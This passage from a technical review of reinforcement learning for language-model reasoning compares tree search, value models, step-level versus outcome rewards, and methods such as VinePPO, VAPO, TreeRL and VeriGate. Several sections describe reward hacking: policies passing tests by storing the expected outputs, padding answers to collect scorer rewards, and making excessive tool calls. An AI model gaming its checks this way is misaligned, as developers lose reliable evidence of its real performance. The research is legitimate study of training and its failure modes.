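| 1 (no tree) | 28.60% | 47.15% | 51.02% |

A mixture of branching and fresh starts did best with all three models. With two of them, branching without fresh starts did worse than not branching. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and the scores are the best reached during training, so the exact differences are uncertain. On the 500 MATH problems alone, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ still beat both extremes with every model.

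The choice of branching point also mattered. Some earlier methods branch where the policy is most uncertain about the next token, but the likely options can be words such as "can" and "need", after which the answers continue identically. ROSE also accounts for how much the likely next words differ in meaning. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the score from 49.26% to 55.75%, while branching at random points gave 49.02%. Two earlier tree-based methods, TreePO and FR3E, scored 50.21% and 50.62% with the same model, close to ordinary GRPO's 49.64%.

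Other researchers have made similar changes. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches at uncertain tokens, continues each branch for a while, and drops those that don't diverge. It reports faster training and better final results. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) starts its tree with several independent answers and branches from each, so it always samples the opening more than once.

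These experiments suggest that developers can avoid much of the narrowing by keeping some answers independent, but they do not show that this would have made DeepSeek's attempt succeed. Zhao and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters and answers of at most 4,096 tokens. They also scored finished answers with a rule, so their search, unlike DeepSeek's, did not depend on a value model.

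## Does tree search train better when its value estimates are better?

DeepSeek also said its tree search failed because an accurate value model is hard to train. Other researchers have since measured the errors of such models, trained better ones, and built tree searches that don't use a value model.

### Why an unfinished solution is hard to value

The value of a partial solution is the average final reward the policy would earn by continuing from it. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the value is the chance of success. But each attempt gives the value model a label of 1 or 0, even if the true chance is 0.6, and the policy rarely writes the same long partial solution twice. The value model therefore has to generalize from other partial solutions, which may differ from this one by a single decisive digit.

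Long reasoning makes values harder to estimate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points out that a model trained to reason at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote at the start, so the opening is a poor predictor of the final reward. Suppose a solution to the ticket problem charges the children full price. The partial solution is worth almost as much as a correct one if the policy nearly always catches this mistake later, but its value is close to zero if the policy rarely does. The value model has to predict how likely the policy is to catch the mistake, and that likelihood changes as the policy learns to check its work.

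Rollouts can estimate the value without a value model, but an accurate estimate takes many of them. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine rollouts has a standard error of 0.17, and one from 256 has a standard error of 0.03.

Errors in value estimates also do more damage in training than at inference. Wei and colleagues distinguish between scores that guide the search on one problem and scores that serve as a lasting training target. A bad score used only to guide search spoils one answer. In DeepSeek's loop, the value model helped choose the solutions used to train both the policy and the next value model, so its errors could carry over from round to round.

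### What λ does in PPO

PPO uses the same kind of value model, which makes it a simpler place to study the problem. It usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Let $V(s_t)$ be the predicted value of the text before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward, which is zero until the last token. The method first measures how much each token changes the prediction, then adds up these changes with shrinking weights:

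$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the change in predicted value from the next token. Between these values, the weight on the final reward shrinks as a token gets further from the end. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight is 0.60 for a token ten places before the end, 0.006 for one 100 places before, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for one 1,000 places before. Early in a long answer, the advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens.

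DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH dataset, using a 16-billion-parameter model with 2.4 billion parameters active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but nearly matched GRPO with $\lambda = 1.0$.

At $\lambda = 1$, the value model only supplies a baseline, so its errors make the updates noisier but do not change their average direction. DeepSeek's result suggests that this baseline was about as useful as GRPO's group average, although it required an extra network, usually about as large as the policy. The poor result at $\lambda = 0.95$ suggests that the value model's predictions were misleading when the updates relied on them. It doesn't show whether a better-trained value model would have had the same problem.

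### VinePPO replaces the value network with fresh rollouts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model's ability to resume from any piece of text. At the start of each step, the current policy writes $K$ extra completions, normally nine. The value is the fraction that reach the right answer, as in soft labelling for PRMs. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. The policy does not train on the extra completions.

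To measure the accuracy of both kinds of estimate, the team ran 256 completions from each step of DeepSeekMath 7B's solutions to MATH problems and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the resulting average. The accuracy of PPO's value network started low and climbed to 65%, while that of the nine-rollout estimates stayed between 70% and 90%. That is surprisingly high, because nine rollouts can only give multiples of one ninth, none of which is within 0.05 of one half. Most of the partial solutions must have been close to certain to succeed or to fail.

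The network did much worse at comparing steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point about as often as random guessing would. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of value-model quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9. This is probably because a network can do well on this measure by telling easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't tell good steps from bad ones in the same solution. The network's errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

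They then trained 1.1- and 7-billion-parameter models by both methods, with settings tuned for PPO. Only the value estimates differed, so the comparison isolates their effect. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both models, on both GSM8K and MATH. The extra completions made each update up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in so many fewer updates that it took about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the larger one. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then 9 increased accuracy further.

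PPO ran with $\lambda = 1$ in these experiments, so a fading reward can't explain why it did worse than VinePPO. PPO used its value network only as a baseline, so VinePPO's gain must have come mostly from less noisy updates.

The method takes much more computation when answers are long, and Kazemnejad and colleagues capped theirs at 1,024 tokens. With nine completions per step, a 500-token answer with ten steps needs about $10 \times 9 \times 250 = 22{,}500$ extra tokens, because the average completion covers half of the answer. An answer 20 times as long with steps of the same size has 20 times as many starting points, and each completion is 20 times as long. It therefore needs 400 times as many extra tokens, or about 9 million.

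### VAPO trains a value model for long answers

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, argues that value models could beat group averages if trained properly. It starts from Qwen2.5-32B and makes seven changes to PPO, three of which concern the value model or the use of its predictions.

The first was to train the value model before the policy. Developers often start it as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and tends to rate unfinished ones too low. Yue and colleagues therefore kept the policy fixed for the first 50 steps while the value model learned from the results of its answers. The second change was to use $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's own targets, so that it always learns from the true outcome, and a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy. The third was to make the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $l$:

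$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The table shows AIME 2024 scores, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero method, with GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the value model first | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for the value model and the policy | 33 |
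| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

With the usual settings, PPO's value model failed, and the policy stopped reasoning and answered questions directly. VAPO didn't crash in any run, and three repetitions all peaked at 60 or 61.

VAPO's success depended on its value model. Under the length formula, the weights in the GAE sum still cover only about 5% of an answer, so the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths at the first token. Information about the outcome reaches the early tokens through the value model's predictions. These must have been reasonably good, even though answers were long and rewarded only at the end.

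Better value estimates account for only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO does not do, and without this its lead was only four points. Yue and colleagues report that VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many updates, but each VAPO update also trains a second network.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026) varied the value model more directly by giving it extra context besides the partial solution. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of the value models in PPO and VAPO from early in training. On one Qwen3 model, PPO with the better-informed value model averaged 50.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO and 46.2% for DAPO. On another Qwen3 model, it averaged 3.7 points higher than ordinary PPO. Together with the VinePPO results, this is good evidence that better value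 estimates improve training, although neither experiment used the estimates to guide a tree search.

### Step advantages from a tree of checked answers

ROSE estimated values from the share of correct answers in each branch of its tree. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already used this idea in training. Its method generates six complete answers to a question, picks the two most uncertain tokens in each, and generates two new continuations from each of those points. This produces 30 answers in six small trees.

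If $V(s)$ is the fraction of correct answers among the $n$ that pass through step $s$, the step's advantage is

$$A(s) = \frac{\big(V(s) - V(\text{root})\big) + \big(V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first difference compares the step with all the answers to the question, and the second compares it with the point just before. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ reduces the weight of early steps, which appear in many answers and would otherwise have too much influence on the update.

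Suppose six answers to the ticket problem form a single tree and three are correct, so the root's value is 0.5. Four of the six start with the right price for a child's ticket, but two of those four then miscalculate 3 × 6 as 16.

| Step | Answers through it | Correct | Value | Minus root | Minus parent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's ticket costs 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
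| Everyone pays 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| After "costs 6": the children pay 18 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| After "costs 6": the children pay 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| After "16": corrects it and answers 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| After "16": answers 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

GRPO would give every step of the corrected answer an advantage of +1, including the mistake. The tree gives the mistake a small penalty and the correction a large reward. This partly answers the Kimi team's objection to value functions, because the policy still learns to recover from errors.

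Hou and colleagues call these advantages inherently resistant to reward hacking because they come from the current policy's checked answers. This is reasonable in that there is no learned scorer to exploit, but the policy can still exploit flaws in the checker. The estimates are also very noisy. If only two answers pass through a step with a 50% chance of success, the step's estimated value will be 0 or 1 half the time.

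### Do trees beat independent answers at the same cost?

Answers in a tree share their openings, so a policy can generate more of them with the same number of tokens. Hou and colleagues compared 30 answers from their tree search with 16 independently sampled answers. On one set of olympiad problems, the tree search used 12% more tokens and found at least one correct answer for 56.9% of problems, compared with 52.4% for independent sampling. Standard MCTS did worse than independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

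Two other groups have since repeated the training comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TreeRL against GRPO in *Attention as a Compass*, while developing their own method, AttnRL. *GraphPO* (2026) includes a similar comparison. The table gives average accuracy, which is comparable only within a row because the benchmarks differ between rows.

| Experiment | Starting model | Independent answers | TreeRL |
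|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GLM4-9B | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Original | Qwen2.5-14B | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Original | Qwen2.5-7B distilled from R1 | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| AttnRL's comparison | Qwen-1.5B distilled from R1 | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| AttnRL's comparison | Qwen-7B distilled from R1 | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| GraphPO's comparison | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.3% | 35.1% |

In the AttnRL comparison, TreeRL did essentially no better than GRPO. Both starting models had learned to reason from R1's answers and could already solve many of the training questions. When all the initial answers to a question were right, the additional branches were right too in about 70% to 80% of cases. Every advantage was then zero, so the extra branches provided no training signal. AttnRL skips many such questions and branches at steps that receive high attention from later text. It reached 57.2% and 68.7% with the two models, so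 choosing where to sample seems to matter more than using a tree.

The number of training answers could also explain the original gain with Qwen2.5-14B. TreeRL trained on all 30 answers from its tree, while the comparison model trained on 16 independent answers. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the tree's answers, average accuracy was 41.3%, slightly below the 41.6% from independent answers. Producing more answers with few extra tokens is a real benefit of the tree, but the policy could train on them without step-level advantages. The step comparisons seem to help somewhat, since removing the comparison with the parent step lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Hou and colleagues did not report a run that used all 30 answers with plain outcome rewards, which would have separated the effect of more answers from the effect of step-level advantages.

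Token counts and generation times are not always equal either. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* used TreeRL's published settings and counted an average of 11,030 generated tokens, 26% more than the 8,756 for GRPO with 16 answers. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that their tree takes about twice as long to generate as independent answers, because current software is not designed for branching.

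TreePO also computes each step's advantage from the success of its branches. In GraphPO's comparison, it averaged 35.7%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO and 34.1% for DAPO. In the ROSE experiments, it was only about half a point ahead of GRPO. *TreeAdv* (2026) notes that TreePO needs additional rollouts and scoring to compare steps, so its lead at equal compute may be even smaller.

Papers on some other tree methods report clearer gains. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), a method called TEMPO reached GRPO's best MATH accuracy about 1.4 times as fast on the same hardware, then exceeded it. Training time on the same hardware is a fairer measure of the compute each method needs than the number of updates or answers. *TreeRPO* (2025) reports that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its method outperformed GRPO by 2.9% on average and produced answers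 that were 18.1% shorter.

To improve its value estimates, *GraphPO* pools the final-answer outcomes of branches that reach the same intermediate result by different routes. For example, if one branch has two right answers out of two and the other has one out of four, full pooling gives both a value of 3/6 = 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.25. GraphPO averaged 40.9%, 5.2 points more than TreePO. But GraphPO also rewards shorter routes and moves sampling away from duplicate branches, so pooling may account for only part of the difference.

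### DeepSearch puts MCTS inside training

TreeRL only branches from answers that the policy has already written. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used a full MCTS during training, much as DeepSeek tried to do. The main difference is that no value model guides the search. The search continues branches until they end in an answer, a rule marks the answer +1 or −1, and this result passes back up the tree. Steps near the end receive most of the credit, a step halfway along the path gets half, and the earliest steps get a tenth.

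If none of the new answers is correct, the search passes back the wrong answer the policy was most confident in, so that training corrects that mistake. DeepSearch also changes how the search chooses where to go next. It compares all the unexplored endpoints at once, favoring those whose parent has a high value and those deeper in the tree. This replaces walking down from the root, which can keep the search in one promising part of the tree for a long time. On 1,200 very hard problems, the change cut the average search from 210 iterations to 189, but each tree still took about 18 minutes.

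To reduce computation, Wu and colleagues searched only on problems that the policy solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and they stored correct solutions for reuse. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already received 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and was improving only slowly.

| Further training | Updates | GPU-hours | Average accuracy |
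|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

At about 330 GPU-hours, DeepSearch was 1.17 points ahead of DAPO, and almost six times as much ordinary training did not close the gap. The lead is small, but it was measured across six benchmarks with 32 samples per problem. DeepSearch's choice of hard problems and its stored solutions may have contributed to the lead, along with the tree search.

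The first version of DeepSearch lowered accuracy from 61.70% to 60.27%, even though it also used checked answers. Wu and colleagues then changed how results pass back up the tree and initially gave every step the advantage of its final answer, which raised accuracy to 61.38%. Accuracy then rose to 61.85% when each step got its own advantage, to 62.32% with changes to normalization, and to 62.95% with the new way of choosing endpoints.

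The new rule for passing back results did not make the value estimates more accurate. Suppose a step halfway along the path leads first to a right answer and then to a wrong one. Under the old rule, its value rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0. Under the new rule, it stays at 0.5, because later failures don't lower the value of a step that has led to a right answer. A step with one success and nine failures can therefore have the same value as a step with one success and no failures. This is a poor estimate of the policy's chance of success, but it may suit very hard problems, where right answers are rare and a search that counted every failure would soon stop exploring the steps that led to them.

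### What DeepSeek's search lacked

rStar-Math (2025) used MCTS to produce training solutions and trained its step scorer on preferences between steps. Such a scorer only has to rank the better step above the worse one, not predict an exact chance of success. This suits estimates based on a handful of rollouts, because a few attempts can separate a step that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, even if they can't distinguish a 60% success rate from 70%. Training on preferences also teaches the scorer to rank steps directly, a task that PPO's value networks did badly in the VinePPO tests.

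Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (Nature, 2025) searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language. A proof checker verifies every step, so an invalid one can't become part of a finished proof. This makes the problem more like chess, where a program can always tell which moves are legal. But a valid step may still lead nowhere, so the search has to judge which steps are worth pursuing.

| System | Support that DeepSeek does not report using in its search | What remains uncertain |
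|---|---|---|
| TreeRL and TreePO | Step advantages from checked answers | Few answers pass through each step |
| DeepSearch | Checked answers instead of a value model | Its values do not measure the chance of success |
| rStar-Math | A scorer trained to rank steps | The scorer can still be wrong |
| AlphaProof | A check of every formal step | Whether a valid step is useful |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of value estimates in a tree search. VinePPO comes closest, since it changed only the values, but it trained on single answers with no search. A similar test of DeepSeek's method would run the same search twice, with the same policy and the same limit on branches, once with a learned value model and once with values from many fresh rollouts. If only the second run kept improving, the value model was the obstacle. If both stopped improving at the same point, the narrow branching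 was more likely the cause. The PPO results suggest that better values would have helped DeepSeek, but the first version of DeepSearch made its model worse even though it used no value model.

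## When does rewarding each step teach more than rewarding the answer?

VinePPO, TreeRL and DeepSearch all derive their step-level signals from checked final answers. If the policy never reaches a correct answer, those signals disappear, just as a plain outcome reward would. This happens mostly on hard questions, where researchers had expected step-level signals to help most.

### How often an outcome reward gives no signal

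Suppose a policy solves a question with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers. GRPO learns nothing from the rewards if the answers are all right or all wrong, and the chance of that is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a success rate of 1% and 16 answers, the chance that every answer is wrong is 85%. The table gives other cases, along with the number of answers the policy would need to write for a 90% chance of getting at least one right.

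| Success rate | No signal from 16 answers | Answers needed for a 90% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 2,302 |
| 1% | 85.1% | 230 |
| 5% | 44.0% | 45 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 22 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 7 |

More sampling can therefore replace a step scorer when the success rate is a few percent, but it soon becomes very expensive below that.

Such questions are common in training sets. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that every sampled answer from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was wrong on 45.6% of the questions in the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. After one pass of GRPO training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version did only slightly better. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, that penalty still acts on these questions and can undo earlier learning.

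GRPO gives every token of an answer equal credit, according to a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), so a group with both right and wrong answers provides only a coarse signal.

### What theory proves about the data needed

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie calculate how much data this lack of detail costs. Their learner has a fixed set of attempts recorded from an older policy, with only the total reward of each. It finds the step-reward function whose sums best match those totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. For $|D|$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the error in predicting a new policy's performance is, up to a constant, at most

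$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the new policy takes that step from that state to how often the old policy did.

For example, a corridor might have 20 junctions, where going left or right leads to the same next junction. The old policy chose at random and the new one always goes left. The new policy takes each left turn twice as often, so $C = 2$, but it takes the all-left route $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the amount of data outcome supervision needs depends on the 2 rather than the million, even though a total reward describes a complete route. Many routes pass through the same junction,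 and any path into it can be followed by any path out. Large errors in the estimated step rewards therefore can't cancel out in all of the totals.

Outcome supervision thus needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$. That factor can be large, because the number of attempts in this bound grows with $H^3$, which is a million for 100 steps.

The theorem is less informative for language models than for corridors, because a language model's state is all the text so far, and two solutions that diverge never return to the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that in this case the two ratios are essentially the same. If the old policy solved a problem 1% of the time and the new one always solves it, $C$ must be at least 100, and if the old policy never solved it, the bound is infinite. Outcome and process supervision then have equally weak guarantees,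 so they could still differ greatly in practice.

The theorem also assumes that process supervision reveals true step rewards, not a PRM's estimates. If only the final answer earns a reward, the true step rewards of a correct ticket solution are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which give no information beyond the outcome. For one kind of estimate, the paper also shows that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy preserves the best policy if the advantages are accurate. Rewarding each step by the chance of success itself can lead to a policy that scores at least a third of a point worse on a scale from 0 to 1. This agrees with the experiments on progress rewards, where a policy trained with that kind of reward learned to open with an empty phrase.

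The theorem concerns how much information the data contain, and GRPO may not use all of it. GRPO never fits a step-reward function to past attempts, and it discards the rewards from any group in which every attempt fails. PURE's reported threefold reduction in updates is therefore consistent with the theorem.

When the learner collects its own data, step rewards and outcome rewards are not equivalent in general. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from outcome rewards takes at most about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step rewards if some fixed set of data could cover every policy well. Without that condition, they show that the gap can be exponential even in problems with two steps. In their construction, the reward function has $d$ parameters, and a learner given step rewards finds a policy within $\varepsilon$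 of optimal in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. A learner given only outcome rewards needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$, because it is in effect searching for one hidden direction among a vast number, and almost every attempt earns the same reward.

### Does GRPO already reward steps?

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO assigns credit to steps because answers to the same question often begin with the same text. When several answers share an opening, the opening receives the sum of their advantages, which has the same effect as rewarding it with the average result of those answers. The equivalence is exact if training makes one update per batch of answers and weights every token equally.

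In the example of the four ticket answers from the beginning, suppose that A, B and C start with the same words and then diverge. The four answers have an average reward of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433.

| Stretch of text | Answers that share it | Average reward | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2, both correct | A, B, C | 0.33 | +0.19 |
| Step 3: the children pay 18 | A, C | 0.50 | +0.58 |
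| Step 4: the total is 42 | A | 1 | +1.73 |
| Step 3 onwards: the children pay 16 | B | 0 | −0.58 |
| Step 4: the total is 32 | C | 0 | −0.58 |
| Everything, with full-price children | D | 0 | −0.58 |

The correct opening gains slightly and each mistake is penalized, even though two of the three answers that use the opening fail. This is consistent with the theorem about equal credit, because every token of answer B still gets −0.58. The opening gains because A's +1.73 outweighs the penalties from B and C on the words all three share.

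However, the hidden step reward is missing where it would be most useful. If all the answers are wrong, every average is zero, so no step gets more credit than another. Once an answer diverges from the others, the rest of its text all gets the same credit, including any wrong or unnecessary steps. Two wordings of the same step also count as different text, although training on one will usually affect the other.

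Sullivan and Koller measured how often answers overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With six answers per question, 99.8% of the groups had some step structure, but two answers that start with the same word can be enough to create it. The length of the shared text is more informative, and it grew sharply as accuracy levelled off. The hidden reward is therefore most detailed late in training, when the policy's answers are more alike.

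Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in giving an opening shared by ten answers ten times the influence of an opening used once. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. With the R1-distilled model, λ-GRPO averaged 57.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 51.8% before training. Without a penalty for drift, λ-GRPO averaged 55.8% and GRPO 48.4%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.6 points in one setting and lost 0.2 in the other. Weighting by frequency is arguably not a flaw, since it makes the update follow the policy's average reward, but reducing it gives rare approaches more influence. None of these runs used a learned PRM, so they don't show that GRPO's hidden step rewards can replace one.

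### Fading the process reward in video editing

The clearest evidence on when step rewards help comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose film-trailer editor made far too many tool calls when it trained on a fixed process reward. They compared four kinds of editing task: choosing shots (Content Selection), putting them in order (Narrative Sequencing), deciding where each clip starts and ends (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). They trained the model on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 from six other films.

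| Task | Turns before training | Score before training | Outcome reward only | With fixed process reward | With faded process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 22 | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 15 | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 22 | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 87 | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The final model did worse than the model trained on outcome reward alone on every task except Fine Cut. Fading the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 gave the best score on Fine Cut and a smaller gain on Narrative Sequencing, and lowered scores only slightly on the other two tasks.

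The length of Fine Cut probably explains part of its gain. Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge each turn of the untrained model's attempts. In Content Selection, 55% of turns were good and 9% were bad. In Fine Cut, 17% were good and 36% were bad, so good and bad turns were much more mixed within the same attempt. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. The temporary process reward also seems to have taught lasting habits. The faded model looked at 130 video frames per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only model and 32 before training.

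For Fine Cut, though, language models provide the whole outcome score, while a fixed rule scores Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing. The process judge and the outcome judge were different versions of Google's Gemini and may share biases, so some of the Fine Cut gain could come from edits that both score too highly. Narrative Sequencing avoids this problem but had only 15 test tasks. Zhao and colleagues also chose the fading period after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they report no repeated training runs.

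More detailed feedback did not by itself improve results. Another method trained the model to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself with extra information. When the copy was given the reference answers, the model's overall score barely changed, from 0.284 before training to 0.277 after. When the copy was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

### A problem that the model rarely solves

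*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested dense rewards on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x - 3y)(3x + 2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include $(0, 0)$, so the answer is 117.

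Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer only, and to 92.2% after training with a dense reward.

Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts a policy needs before it earns a reward. If a solution has five stages and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes all five in $0.3^5 = 0.24\%$ of attempts, or about one in 410. If it could earn credit for each stage and master them one at a time, it would need about three attempts to see a success at each.

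For the dense reward, Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter language model look for five milestones, such as finding the correct relationships between $x$ and $y$. They included several safeguards against reward hacking:

- The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so later progress earned more than stopping early.
- A program checked the final answer and gave 1.0 for 117, whatever the milestones. It gave 0.6 for 118, which counts $(0, 0)$ twice.
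- Going round in circles without reaching 117 cost 0.3.
- Failing to put a final answer in a box cost 0.5.

A wrong answer could therefore earn at most 0.6. Clay and colleagues trained a copy of the policy to avoid the correct solution until it never produced 117, then trained it with dense rewards. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but its accuracy stayed at zero. They see this as partial relearning, but it is also a local optimum, because the model was earning about the most it could for a wrong answer and never sampled the correct one, which would have earned more.

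The test is narrow. Clay and colleagues wrote the milestones with the solution in hand, so the reward contained most of a worked answer. They also trained and tested on the same problem, and a model can improve at that by memorizing the answer, 117. They report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from their own, but the experiment doesn't show that it got better at other problems.

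Outcome rewards can also work when the starting success rate is low. In a simpler task, where models had to produce a particular film quotation, Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% with a reward only for the complete quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, which began at 0.5%, reached 10.0% with that reward and 48.8% with a dense reward for getting closer to the exact wording. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and it didn't learn to with either reward. Partial credit helps only if some of the model's attempts are already closer to success than others, and if small improvements can lead from those attempts to the goal.

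### When dense rewards are worth the risk

A step reward is most useful when the policy makes recognizable progress but rarely solves the problem, or when long attempts mix many good and bad steps. The benefit in the first case shrinks as training succeeds. As the success rate on a question rises from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-answer groups with no outcome signal falls from 85% to 19%. Meanwhile, each further update can lead the policy to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

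*VeriGate* applies this logic to each question, using PRM scores only when every answer in the group is wrong and otherwise training on the outcome reward alone. The table gives averages over the paper's six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcome reward (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, for all questions | 10.0% |
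| Product of PRM scores, only if all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate step rewards, for all questions | 21.7% |
| Separate step rewards, only if all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

Using the PRM only on groups with no right answer made far more difference than the form of its reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. The gain is 3.0 percentage points over GRPO and only 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. The best version still adds up the scores of later steps, so a policy could earn more by padding its wrong answers, but only on questions where all its answers are wrong.

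The restriction limits the damage from a poor scorer but does not improve the scorer. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems and much less well on DAPO-MATH, where groups fail most often. On a set of questions that GRPO still failed after one pass through the data, accuracy with *VeriGate* also stayed close to zero. A developer considering step rewards for hard problems should therefore test whether, among wrong answers to those problems, the scorer gives higher scores to those that make real progress than to those that make none.

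Long tasks call for gradually reducing the weight of the process reward instead. When some long attempts in a group succeed and others fail, the outcome reward provides a training signal but little information about individual steps. A developer can start reducing the weight when the process reward keeps rising but the outcome reward has levelled off. In both cases, a correct result should earn more than any amount of partial credit.

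## Does rewarding only the final answer produce sound reasoning?

A correct result can come from bad reasoning. In the ticket problem, a solution that wrongly charges for three adults and one child still gets the right total, 36 + 6 = 42. That solution and a lucky guess both earn the same reward as a sound solution. Checkers can also be exploited. A program can pass its tests by storing the outputs that the tests expect, and repetitive answers passed the checker in the PURE experiments. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues trace such failures to the information that a checker discards. A checker that ignores the steps gives the same reward to a careful deduction and a correct guess with invented reasoning.

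A policy can therefore hack both an outcome reward and a PRM. How much this matters depends on how often bad reasoning leads to right answers and whether training makes that more common.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

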